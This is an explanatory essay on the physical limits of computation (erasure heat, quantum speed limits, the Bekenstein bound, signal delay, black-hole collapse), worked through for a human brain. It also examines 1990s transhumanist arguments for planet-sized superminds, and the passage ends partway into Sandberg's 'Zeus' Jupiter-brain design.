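# Physical limits on intelligence and the idea of superminds built from extreme matter

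## The physical laws that limit computation

The laws of physics limit what any computer can do. A given lump of matter can hold only so much information and change its state only so many times a second. Signals cross it no faster than light. Erasing information must release heat, and matter packed too tightly collapses into a black hole. Ordinary electronics operate so far below most of these limits that their makers seldom run into them. But the limits are important for estimating how powerful a thinking machine could become if its builders could use a whole planet, a star, or matter as dense as an atomic nucleus.

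From the 1980s on, a small circle of scientists and futurists imagined superminds, thinking systems far beyond any human or human organisation in speed, memory or ability. They tried to work out from known physics how large and how fast such a system could be. Two papers collect most of the physics involved, and both rely on a few short formulas. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, surveyed the limits on computers of planetary size and beyond. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked what a single kilogram of matter could compute if physics were the only limit.

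The human brain, which has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, is a convenient test case for these limits. The brain figures below are calculated from the formulas and are not published findings.

### Bits, operations and erasures

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Anything with two states that a measurement can tell apart can store one bit, such as a switch that is up or down or a magnet that points one way or the other. Ten such objects have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, and in general an object with N distinguishable states can hold log₂ N bits. An operation is one elementary change of state, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1.

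Erasing a bit sets it to a fixed value, say 0, whatever its value was before, so nobody can work out afterwards what it had been. Flipping a bit is not erasure, because a second flip restores the old value. The logical operation AND, which takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A machine has to give off heat when an operation loses information, but not when the operation can be reversed.

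| Limit | Formula | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | heat ≥ kT ln 2 | heat released for each erased bit |
| Margolus-Levitin | rate ≤ 4E/h for a single change, 2E/h for a long sequence | changes of state per second |
| Bekenstein | bits ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | information inside a sphere |
| Speed of light | S = length/(signal speed × cycle time) | how far a system can act as one |
| Schwarzschild radius | r = 2GM/c² | how small a mass can be before it becomes a black hole |

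Here T is temperature in kelvins, E energy, R radius and M mass. The constants are Boltzmann's k (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), Planck's h (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), ħ = h/2π, the speed of light c (3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second) and the gravitational constant G (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres per kilogram per second squared).

### The heat of forgetting

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that a logical operation must release heat only if it loses information, and that the minimum is kT ln 2 for each lost bit. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1949, too broadly, that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025).

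Erasing a bit releases heat because of the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible arrangements and an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing it sets it to 0, which leaves one arrangement and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. If they are at temperature T, this means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Lloyd explains this in terms of information. The basic laws of motion never carry two different starting states into one final state, so the erased bit's information must go elsewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules.

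At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that used all 20 of its watts to erase bits, at perfect efficiency, could erase 20/(2.97 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, every second. The minimum is proportional to temperature. Sandberg gives 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, where the same 20 watts could erase about a hundred times as many bits per second.

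Landauer's limit holds on average, so a single erasure may release less heat. It assumes that the bit's earlier value was entirely unknown and that the surroundings stay at one temperature. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews some apparent exceptions, which arise when the surroundings keep a trace of earlier contact with the bit. The heat released at a given moment can then fall below kT ln 2, but a corrected formula that includes the correlation between the bit and its surroundings still holds. These exceptions would do little to reduce the heat released by a large, warm machine.

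Landauer's limit also explains why Maxwell's demon cannot violate the second law of thermodynamics. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones through a trapdoor, creating a temperature difference without doing work, which the second law forbids. Charles Bennett pointed out in 1982 that the demon can gather information without generating heat but must erase its memory before it can start another round, and that erasing it releases enough heat to at least cancel the gain.

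Landauer's limit had only theoretical support for half a century, until a laboratory in Lyon tested it in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment in full. The bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, so that each spot acted as a shallow energy well. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left well and 1 when it was in the right. At full laser strength, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second, moved the water past the bead so that the drag pushed it towards the left well, and then raised the barrier again. The bead ended up on the left wherever it had started.

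A fast camera tracked the bead, and the team used its path and the drag force to compute the heat released. They repeated the erasure a few hundred times at each setting. The heat above the minimum was inversely proportional to the duration of the push, which ranged from 5 to 40 seconds. Extended to an infinitely slow erasure, the fitted curve gave 0.72 kT, compared with 0.693 kT from Landauer's formula.

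That agreement is weaker than it looks. The error on each measured point was ±0.15 kT, about a fifth of the limit. The team counted only the runs in which the bead ended in the correct well, and used simulations to estimate the heat from moving the barrier at about a tenth of the limit. The success rate matters because less reliable erasure requires less heat. At one of the slowest settings, the push worked only 80 percent of the time and the average heat over all runs was 0.26 kT. This is below Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT for fully reliable erasure, but above the 0.19 kT minimum for erasure that is 80 percent reliable.

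Later experiments gave better evidence. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* describes a 2014 experiment in which a feedback system imitated the two wells by steering a particle, and reports that the Lyon test had achieved only partial erasure. *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020) reports that the average heat levelled off at the Landauer value in both the Lyon and 2014 experiments, and lists three more tests from 2012 to 2019. In 2025 Chattopadhyay and colleagues sorted the experiments by technology into optics, trapped ions, nuclear magnetic resonance and superconducting circuits.

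In the Lyon team's fit, the excess heat above the Landauer limit is 8.15 kT divided by the duration of the erasure in seconds. The bead would therefore need about 20 minutes to erase a single bit with heat within one percent of the limit. Smaller, faster-responding bits need far less time, but erasing them faster still releases more heat. Commercial hardware operates far above the limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation releases about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about 35,000 times the limit at room temperature, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues put modern computers at a billion times the limit. The two factors probably differ because the first counts the switching of one transistor and the second counts a step of a whole machine.

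### Computing without erasing

If only erasure must produce heat, a computer that never erases anything could in principle run without producing any. This is called reversible computing. Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can be done this way, a result that the French mathematician Yves Lecerf had partly anticipated.

Reversible computers are built from logic gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, its output is the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. A long calculation built from such gates accumulates leftover bits. Bennett's method clears them without erasure by copying out the answer and then running the whole machine backwards, which returns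 every leftover bit to its blank starting value.

Computing without erasing bits requires extra memory. Reilly and Lloyd describe the increase as a constant factor, while Sandberg gives a factor that grows very slowly with the length of the calculation. The brain's figure of 7 × 10²¹ therefore limits erasures, not the total number of operations, although any real machine must erase bits to correct its errors.

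### How fast matter can change

The first well-known limit on the speed of computation was based on mass. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, trace it to Hans Bremermann in 1962. In its usual form, Bremermann's limit is mc²/h, the energy equivalent of a mass divided by Planck's constant, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram and 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ for a brain. The number is of the right order, but the reasoning was flawed. Lloyd reports complaints that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which many people take to mean that a brief event needs a large energy. Sandberg quotes Landauer's scathing remark about arguments of this type, that anyone can write such a formula over lunch, and "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins."

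*The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, proves that a system's energy limits how quickly it can move from one state to a distinct one. In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a sum of waves, one for each energy the system might have, and the wave for energy Eₙ goes through Eₙ/h cycles per second. Two states are distinct if a measurement could always tell them apart, which requires the overlap between them to be zero. A system reaches a distinct state when its waves have drifted far enough out of step that the overlap with the starting state vanishes. Low-energy waves cycle slowly, so a system with little energy cannot make this change quickly.

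The proof takes three lines. Let pₙ be the probability of finding energy Eₙ. After a time t the overlap A has the real part Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and the imaginary part −Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). For any x that is zero or positive, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Put Eₙt/ħ for x, average over all the energies, and the result is

Re A ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im A,

where E is the average energy. When the system reaches a distinct state, Re A and Im A are both zero. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so that t can be no shorter than h/4E. A system may therefore change into a distinct state at most 4E/h times a second.

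That top rate applies to a system that alternates between two states. Useful computation passes through a long series of different states, which is slower. Margolus and Levitin showed that in a repeating cycle of N distinct states, the average step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E. For N = 2, this is the h/4E of the two-state system. For very large N, it approaches h/2E, which is twice as long. The minimum time rises because a longer cycle needs more energy levels, evenly spaced, and the additional levels raise the average energy. One joule therefore allows at most 2/h, or about 3 × 10³³, steps per second in a long calculation.

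Dividing the work among many processors does not increase the total number of operations per second. Lloyd points out that spreading the same energy over N gates makes each gate run N times more slowly.

For the brain, E = mc² gives 1.4 × (3.00 × 10⁸)² = 1.26 × 10¹⁷ joules. The limit is then about 8 × 10⁵⁰ single changes of state a second, or 4 × 10⁵⁰ in a long sequence. The weak point of this figure is the choice of E. The theorem concerns an isolated system, and it counts energy above the lowest level the system can reach; Margolus and Levitin add in a footnote that if some energies are off limits, the count should start from the lowest permitted one. A brain cannot turn its protons and neutrons into free energy and remain a brain. Their mass contributes nothing to its speed, and the honest figure for any machine made of ordinary stable matter is far lower. (How far the theorem binds computers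 of other designs is also a matter of dispute.)

An older speed limit, due to Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, uses the spread of a system's energy, ΔE, instead of its average. Under this limit, which has the same form, a change takes at least h/(4ΔE). Both limits hold, so a change takes at least the longer of the two times.

Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested the two limits together. They loaded about 20 caesium atoms into a row of traps made of laser light, at most one per trap. A laser pulse as short as 45 billionths of a second put each atom into a superposition of two internal states, which respond differently to the trapping light. One version of the atom was therefore off-centre in its trap and began to slide downhill, while the other stayed where it was, as a record of the starting state. After a chosen delay, a second pulse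 made the two versions interfere. The strength of the interference gave the overlap between the atom's starting state and its current one, which is the quantity in the proof above. The first moments of the slide gave the average energy and the spread in energy.

The team tried 34 combinations of starting state and displacement, and the overlap always stayed within the region that both limits allow. The Mandelstam-Tamm limit was usually the tighter one. The Margolus-Levitin limit was tighter only in a few runs, at later times, when the atom had started in its lowest state and the shift of the trap had barely disturbed it. The experiment therefore confirms the combined limit well, but fewer runs test the Margolus-Levitin limit, which is the one that matters for superminds. A related experiment, *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020), steered a single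 atom at the speed limit while keeping its quantum state intact.

Such experiments involve tiny energies. The traps that Ness and colleagues used were 26 millionths of a kelvin deep, or 3.6 × 10⁻²⁸ joules. The rest energy of a caesium atom is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, more than 10¹⁹ times larger. The theorem follows from elementary quantum mechanics, so this gap is no reason to doubt it. But nobody has observed matter computing with its rest energy, and every calculation that puts mc² into the formula assumes that this is possible.

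### How much fits inside

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius R with total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits.

In Sandberg's sketch of the reason, a limited region with limited energy allows its contents only a limited range of positions and momenta. Classical physics would allow that range to be divided indefinitely and so to hold any amount of information, but quantum uncertainty makes divisions below a certain size indistinguishable. The number of distinguishable states is therefore finite, and its logarithm is the number of bits. In terms of mass instead of energy, the bound is 2.577 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits, with M in kilograms and R in metres. For a brain, treated as a sphere of radius 7 centimetres, this is 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.

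Bekenstein's formula gives a very loose limit. Sandberg uses it to calculate that a single proton could hold 44 bits and a hydrogen atom 4 million, though no one knows how to store them there. In the small quantum computers that Lloyd describes, one atomic nucleus stores one bit. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits if all of it turned into radiation, which is roughly 10¹¹ times less than Bekenstein's figure for a similar object. Sandberg therefore treats the radiation estimate as the tighter limit in practice.

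Black holes are the only objects known to reach the Bekenstein bound, at least in theory. Any mass that shrinks inside its Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², becomes a black hole, and nothing inside can send a signal out, ignoring quantum effects. This formula applies to a mass without rotation or electric charge, either of which changes the critical size. For a brain, the radius is 2.1 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton, so gravitational collapse is not a concern for anyone building at human scale.

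Collapse into a black hole becomes a concern for large machines because the Schwarzschild radius grows in proportion to mass, and the mass of a ball of constant density grows with the cube of its radius. A large enough ball of any density would therefore fit inside its own Schwarzschild radius. For matter as dense as water, the ball's radius equals its Schwarzschild radius at about 4 × 10¹¹ metres. A sphere that size would reach from the Sun into the asteroid belt and weigh as much as 140 million Suns. Denser matter reaches the limit at a smaller radius.

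Combining the two formulas shows that compressing a fixed mass lowers its information capacity, because Bekenstein's bound is proportional to the radius. A brain crushed to its Schwarzschild radius could hold at most 7.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, compared with 2.5 × 10⁴² at its normal size. The maximum number of bits per cubic metre rises with compression until the mass becomes a black hole, and Sandberg showed that the density reached at that point is inversely proportional to the mass.

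### The wait for a signal

Size has a second cost. Nothing travels faster than light, so the parts of a large machine have to wait to hear from one another, and the wait matters more the faster each part works. Sandberg measures this with a delay ratio, S, the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time of one operation:

S = length/(signal speed × cycle time).

When S is far below 1, signals from every part of the machine can reach all the others before the next step. When S is far above 1, each part completes many steps before a signal arrives from the far side, so the machine is more like a group of separate computers exchanging messages.

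For the human brain, Sandberg takes a length of 0.1 metres, a nerve signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle time of 0.001 seconds, which gives S = 0.1/(100 × 0.001) = 1. Microprocessors in 1999 had values between 0.001 and 0.01, and he correctly noted that the problem was growing. A chip two centimetres wide running at 5 billion cycles per second would have an S of about 0.3 even if its signals travelled at the speed of light, and real signals are slower.

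The same arithmetic shows how far one could speed up a brain without changing its character. If light replaced nerve impulses, signals would cross 0.1 metres in a third of a nanosecond. The cycle could then shrink from a millisecond to a third of a nanosecond, a gain of three million times, before S climbed back to 1. Any further gain would require making the brain smaller or accepting that signals take longer than one cycle to cross it. Faster signals could instead allow a larger mind. Sandberg estimates that a mind that thought at human speed, and acted as a whole every tenth of a second or so, could spread over 30,000 kilometres.

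Unlike the other limits, the delay ratio S can be large without breaking any physical law, even though the speed of light is absolute. How much harm a large S does depends on the task. Sandberg gives the example that a minute's delay matters for a frame of video but not for an e-mail. He also notes that the brain copes with its slowness by leaving quick reactions to local circuits while slower, higher-level processes supervise, and he conjectures that a much larger mind could add more such layers.

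### Why the brain's figures lie so far apart

The brain's 8 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state a second are about 10²⁹ times its 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This ratio is the product of two quite different factors.

Landauer's formula uses the 20 watts of power flowing through the brain, while the Margolus-Levitin figure uses the energy contained in its entire mass. At 20 watts, that energy would last 6.3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 200 million years. Lloyd says a main reason real computers are so slow is that nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing. A thermonuclear explosion releases some of this energy, but Lloyd notes that controlling matter in that state so that it carries out logical steps is a separate problem.

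The other part of the factor of 10²⁹ comes from reusing energy. An erasure loses its energy as heat, while the energy that drives a reversible flip stays in the system and can drive the next one. The 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules needed for one erasure at body temperature would allow a bit to flip reversibly every 56 millionths of a billionth of a second, or 1.8 × 10¹³ times a second, for as long as nothing disturbed it. Multiplying 6.3 × 10¹⁵ by 1.8 × 10¹³ gives the factor of 10²⁹.

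The 2.5 × 10⁴² bits that Bekenstein's bound permits are a quantity of storage, so they can't be compared with a rate. A fairer comparison is with the number of atoms in the brain, about 10²⁶. Even if each atom stored one bit, which would be very ambitious, the brain would hold less than a quadrillionth of what the bound permits.

These numbers are bounds that no device can beat, but they don't describe a machine that could come close. To show that a device could come close, a designer has to specify what the parts are made of, what keeps them stable, how data get in and out, and where the heat goes. Lloyd wrote that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". He and Reilly do claim that existing hardware runs individual quantum bits at the speed limit, but only if E is the small energy of the interaction that flips the bit. Scharf and Witkowski add that mathematics also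 imposes limits, which no amount of energy can lift, since some problems need vast numbers of steps and others have no general method of solution.

A design also has to satisfy all the limits at once, and they trade off against each other. Suppose a brain-sized machine at body temperature made 8 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state a second and ran on 20 watts. It could erase only one bit in every 10²⁹ operations. Correcting errors erases bits, so the machine would exceed its power supply if it made and corrected errors more often than that.

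## Why transhumanists of the 1990s expected superminds

Many of the people who first tried to design machines close to these limits were transhumanists. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to escape the limits of human biology, such as ageing and the size of the brain. In the 1990s many of them met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group centred on California who named themselves after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy.

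An early member of the list recalls in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that it was the first place where people discussed Jupiter brains (single computers the size of a planet or larger), Matrioshka brains (computers made of nested shells around a star) and computronium (matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows). In his review, Sandberg thanks the list's debaters and credits an unnamed member with pointing out in 1995 that a larger computer runs hotter because its volume grows faster than its cooling surface.

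The members argued with each other a lot. In 1998 Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, invited 34 people to criticise one of the group's favourite ideas, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen sent comments, and the list then debated them for two weeks.

### The argument in five steps

No single text sets out the whole case for superminds, but four texts from 1992 to 1999 contain all its parts:

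1. Thinking is information processing, and it can run on any suitable matter.
2. Competition rewards whoever turns more matter into computation.
3. Smaller and denser parts work faster.
4. Known physics leaves vast room above the human brain.
5. So someone will build superminds.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for the first premise with a story. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), surgeons replace a failing brain bit by bit with electronic parts that work at least as well. The person's thoughts continue throughout, and by the end the personality is "a pattern impressed on electronic hardware", which can be moved to other hardware like a program. Moravec assumes what he needs to prove, since a sceptic would deny that electronic parts could do everything the tissue did.

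In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reports that participants in a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, broadly agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological matter. But the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", and Vinge admits that it drew few opponents. He names two critics of the idea, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle.

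The argument can still hold with a weaker version of this premise, because a machine could outdo people at science or business whether or not it had any experiences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, took roughly this view in *Re: TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains* (1999), an e-mail to the list. He wrote that conscious experience would need special hardware but that human-level intelligence almost certainly would not.

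For the second premise, Moravec imagined intelligent machines spreading into space. At first they can grow by claiming new territory, but as the frontier shrinks, they have to make better use of the matter they already hold, and the best use is computation. They trade in memory and computing time, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear or merge with others. Two years later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he wrote more bluntly that an entity that falls behind is likely to be "eaten", and that somebody else will put its matter and useful thoughts to work.

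In Sandberg's version, which does not depend on robots, the parts of a civilisation have an incentive to expand the supply of any limited resource they compete for. Expansion creates new demands, which cause more expansion. He concludes that information processing grows exponentially until it reaches the limits of physics and technology, or until another growth pattern replaces this one.

The third premise relies partly on history. Moravec notes that miniaturisation had made the computers of 1992 a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Physics also gives the premise some support, because signals between smaller parts travel less far and more tightly bound particles can change state faster. Sandberg calculates that a computer made of molecules would start to break its own chemical bonds above about 10¹⁵ changes a second. Nuclear reactions have a natural timescale of about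 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, 250 million times shorter than the time per change at that rate, though this doesn't show that nuclear matter can compute.

Speed and density also make cooling harder. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit at room temperature, each cubic centimetre would give off nearly three million watts and vaporise. A computer this fast and dense could therefore work only if it erased very few bits.

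Moravec supported the fourth premise with a calculation. Instead of the Bekenstein bound, he used a more cautious figure of 100 atoms per bit. He estimated that a human mind would fit in 10¹⁵ bits, or 10¹⁸ with a simulated body and surroundings, so a city of a million people would need 10²⁴ bits. At that density, the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities. He gave 10⁵¹ cities for the whole visible universe, though his own figures multiply to 10⁵².

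Nearly all of those atoms are in the Sun, which is hot gas and a poor place to store anything, but the Earth alone has about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰, enough for 10²⁴ cities at the same rate.

Energy is a bigger problem, because Moravec counted the storage the minds would need but not the power to run them. His 10³⁰ cities would have 10³⁶ inhabitants. At the 20 watts of a human brain, they would need 2 × 10³⁷ watts, or about 50 billion times the Sun's output. Even if each mind needed only 10¹⁴ operations a second, a low estimate for the brain, and each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit at room temperature, the total would be about 700 times the Sun's output. The builders would also have taken the Sun apart for its atoms. Unless the minds computed almost entirely without erasing bits or ran very cold, most of them would be inactive in storage at any given time. Still, the Sun's output could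 run 2 × 10²⁵ minds at 20 watts each, so the available energy would allow minds far larger than a human brain.

Vinge used "the Singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress, and he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) similarly argues in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that each step towards superhuman machines brings profits, that armed forces want these advances too, and that there is no natural point at which to stop.

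### What Sandberg's review covers

Sandberg's review in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* is the most careful of the four texts and deals mainly with the third and fourth premises. Sandberg looked for constraints that would apply to any intelligent being, whatever its motives, culture or technology. He identified four factors that shape a very large computer: processing and memory density, processing speed, communication delay, and energy supply.

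Density and speed both have limits, so a single processor cannot keep getting more powerful. Growth must eventually come from many processors working in parallel, as the brain's slow cells do. Delays between processors matter more as the processors get faster, so the builder wants to pack them together. But a compact machine is hard to cool. Spreading it out solves the cooling problem but brings back the delays and makes power harder to distribute. Sandberg thinks that many compromises are possible, and an appendix sketches three of them, which later sections examine.

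The review treats information as patterns and ignores what they mean. It also leaves out software, including the mathematical limits on what any program can solve. Nobody knows to what extent people or machines could write correct programs for a planet-sized computer. A mind also has to learn about the world and act on it, which takes time however fast it thinks. Sandberg concedes that such limits might be harder to overcome than the physical ones, or might make giant computers uneconomical even where physics allows them. He writes that it is unknown whether anyone can build such machines in practice. His introduction gives reasons to expect superminds, but his results show only that the laws he considered do not forbid them.

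### Competition and the cost of coordination

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because competition may increase a civilisation's total computation without producing any very large mind. A billion small competing minds could use up all the available matter just as well as a single large one.

Which of these prevails depends partly on how fast the work of coordination grows with size. Sandberg notes that if every part of a solid computer communicates with every other part, the traffic grows with the sixth power of the radius. Doubling the radius gives eight times as many parts and 64 times as many connections, but only four times as much surface to cool them. A sensible designer would connect each part to only some of the others, but there is less reason to call the parts one mind if they communicate less.

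Companies face a similar problem. A firm can grow by doing more of its work itself, but at some size it becomes cheaper to buy the work from others. Corporations also split as well as merge, and Moravec called their life the closest present-day parallel to his machine economy. In his 1994 talk, he described large entities that sometimes divide or found colonies, although he still expected some to reach the size of planets.

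Damien Sullivan developed the parallel between companies and merged minds further in the debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He described companies in Silicon Valley as forming, dissolving and recombining to suit the work. No one person understands a Boeing 747, yet people connected by language, prices and contracts can build one. Sullivan thought direct links between brains would make this kind of cooperation more efficient without changing its nature. He also doubted that a merged mind would avoid the stupid mistakes corporations make, since individuals make slips and contradict themselves too.

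The comparison with a firm is only an analogy. Employees have their own interests and copies of one program might not, which could make a large mind much easier to hold together than a large firm. But signals would still take time to travel between its parts, even if they all had the same goals. To outcompete a market of smaller minds, a large mind would have to do something they cannot do as efficiently, and none of the four texts includes an example.

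The size of the benefit from extra computation is also uncertain. Hanson pointed out in the same debate that processors had become far faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of economic progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. This is a fair answer to Hanson's evidence, but it doesn't show that more computation would bring large benefits.

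### From possible to built

Even if physics permits a supermind, it doesn't follow that someone will build one. Sullivan's own example was the Moon programme. Enough people and firms came together to send astronauts to the Moon, but they turned to other things when the country stopped supporting the effort, though physics still permitted it.

Bostrom wrote that studies of physical feasibility show at most what will happen if people want it to happen, and even then do not show when. He did not think the steady growth of computing power could fill that gap. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, and Bostrom restated it as exponential growth in computing power for a given amount of money. He thought it had "very little credence" as a guide beyond about fifteen years, long before computing would reach any ultimate physical limit.

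The fastest computer of 1997 performed about 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The Margolus-Levitin bound for the mass of a brain is about 8 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state a second. If one operation counts as one change, reaching that bound would take 129 doublings, or 193 years at 18 months per doubling. Bostrom was willing to trust the trend for about ten of those doublings.

He also argued that the growth must end. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would control a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so computing power cannot keep doubling at a fixed rate unless someone discovers new physics.

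The trend held in the shorter run. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. They passed the first mark in 2005 and the second in 2018. This supports his method over two decades, but it is little evidence for the other hundred-odd doublings.

Even Vinge was less certain than his slogan suggests. In his 1993 essay he described how the Singularity might not happen. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, the hardware of the time might be ten billion times too weak. Progress would then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. In 1998, while calling it foolish to bet, he ranked "no Singularity" second among the possible outcomes because he thought people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

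Vinge and Bostrom were also arguing mainly about machines that surpass humans, which would not need to be the size of a planet. Profit and military rivalry may well explain why someone would build the first such machine. But these motives would lead to a computer made from a whole planet only if they also justified every later enlargement, when the owners may already have more computing power than they know how to use.

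### Whether the limits recede

The five-step argument assumes that the known limits of physics are fixed. Some Extropians thought this assumption was too cautious, and list members argued about it for several days in June 1999.

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains* in response to a paper by the physicist Chris Van Den Broeck about a warp drive, a hypothetical distortion of space that would carry its contents faster than light. In Van Den Broeck's version, the distorted region was tiny on the outside but 200 metres across on the inside, like the Tardis in *Doctor Who*. Yudkowsky saw this as a way round the limit that black holes place on dense computers. A builder could fold many Jupiter brains into such pockets, connect them, and perhaps fold the result up again. He also argued that if humans could push back the apparent limits of physics by a few orders of magnitude every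 couple of years, a superhuman intelligence would probably never hit a ceiling, and he doubted that there was one.

In one of the first replies, Hanson (1999) noted that Van Den Broeck had modelled the pocket as empty. The design needed a few grams of negative mass, so Hanson doubted that the pocket could hold more than a few grams of ordinary matter, and he suspected that anything heavier would collapse into a black hole. The pocket's outer surface was also so small that very little information could get in or out. Sandberg (1999) objected that the warp drive was a "designer metric", meaning that its inventors had chosen the shape of space they wanted without showing that any physically possible arrangement of matter and fields would produce it. He added that getting heat out of a computer, already a major problem in most of his own designs, would be even harder inside a pocket.

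Finney (1999) countered that science had found more limits as it advanced. Nobody before the twentieth century, he wrote, would have suspected the speed-of-light limit or the uncertainty principle. He saw no basis for guessing whether future discoveries would loosen the limits or add to them.

Yudkowsky answered that these were laws, not limits, and that future generations would laugh at the idea that light speed confined anyone. In a later message, he proposed that a physical limit becomes only a practical one once someone has published a loophole in it. He also thought the laws themselves might be changeable, on the grounds that anything real can be modified. Finney replied that this used the word "real" in two senses, one for objects and another for laws. Another member had told the list that extropy was about exceeding limits, and someone replied, "We have to distinguish our wishes from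 reality."

Both sides could find examples, because people use "limit" for claims of very different strength. Some are engineering estimates. In 1997 Bostrom thought that optical methods might get the lines on a chip down to 0.13 micrometres, and chipmakers later used them to print lines less than half as wide. Others are theoretical claims that later work corrects. Landauer narrowed von Neumann's claim about heat, and Margolus and Levitin gave Bremermann's speed limit a sounder basis, but nobody broke a law of physics.

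The speed of light and the second law of thermodynamics are much more secure limits, because many experiments support them and other well-tested physics depends on them. The Bekenstein bound has a strong theoretical case but no direct test, so a future theory of gravity might revise it. None of these limits is certain, but given the evidence for the speed of light limit, the record of chipmakers does not help predict whether it will be overturned.

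Yudkowsky's test, whether a loophole has been published, is also too easy to pass. In general relativity, a theorist can write down almost any shape of space and then calculate what matter would produce it. A warp drive would require negative energy in amounts and arrangements that no one knows how to make. Until someone learns how, a paper on warp drives only describes what a builder would need and does not remove the limit.

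## A solid computer the size of a planet

The most detailed design for a Jupiter brain is Zeus, which Sandberg sketched in an appendix to his review. Zeus is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like carbon, 9,000 kilometres in radius, about 40 percent wider than the Earth and 1.8 times as massive. It runs at 4 kelvins, one degree above the temperature of deep space. The circuits are quantum dots, specks of material small enough to confine single electrons, and they compute reversibly. A shell around the ball keeps out radiation and holds the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shell supply the power. The carbon would come from the cores of giant planets or from gas lifted off a star.

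The design relies only on known physics, so anyone can check it against gravity, heat and the speed of light.

### How large a ball of diamond can be

The weight of a planet-sized ball squeezes its centre, and above some pressure the chemical bonds there give way. Sandberg estimated that pressure from the strength of a single bond. Suppose the atoms sit in a cubic grid with spacing l. Each square metre of a layer then holds 1/l² atoms, so a pressure P pushes on each atom with a force of Pl². Pushing an atom the whole distance l into its neighbour takes work equal to Pl³. He assumed that the crystal collapses when this work equals the energy of one bond, E:

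P = E/l³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁹/(1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰)³ = 1.64 × 10¹¹ pascals,

which is 164 gigapascals, or about 1.6 million atmospheres.

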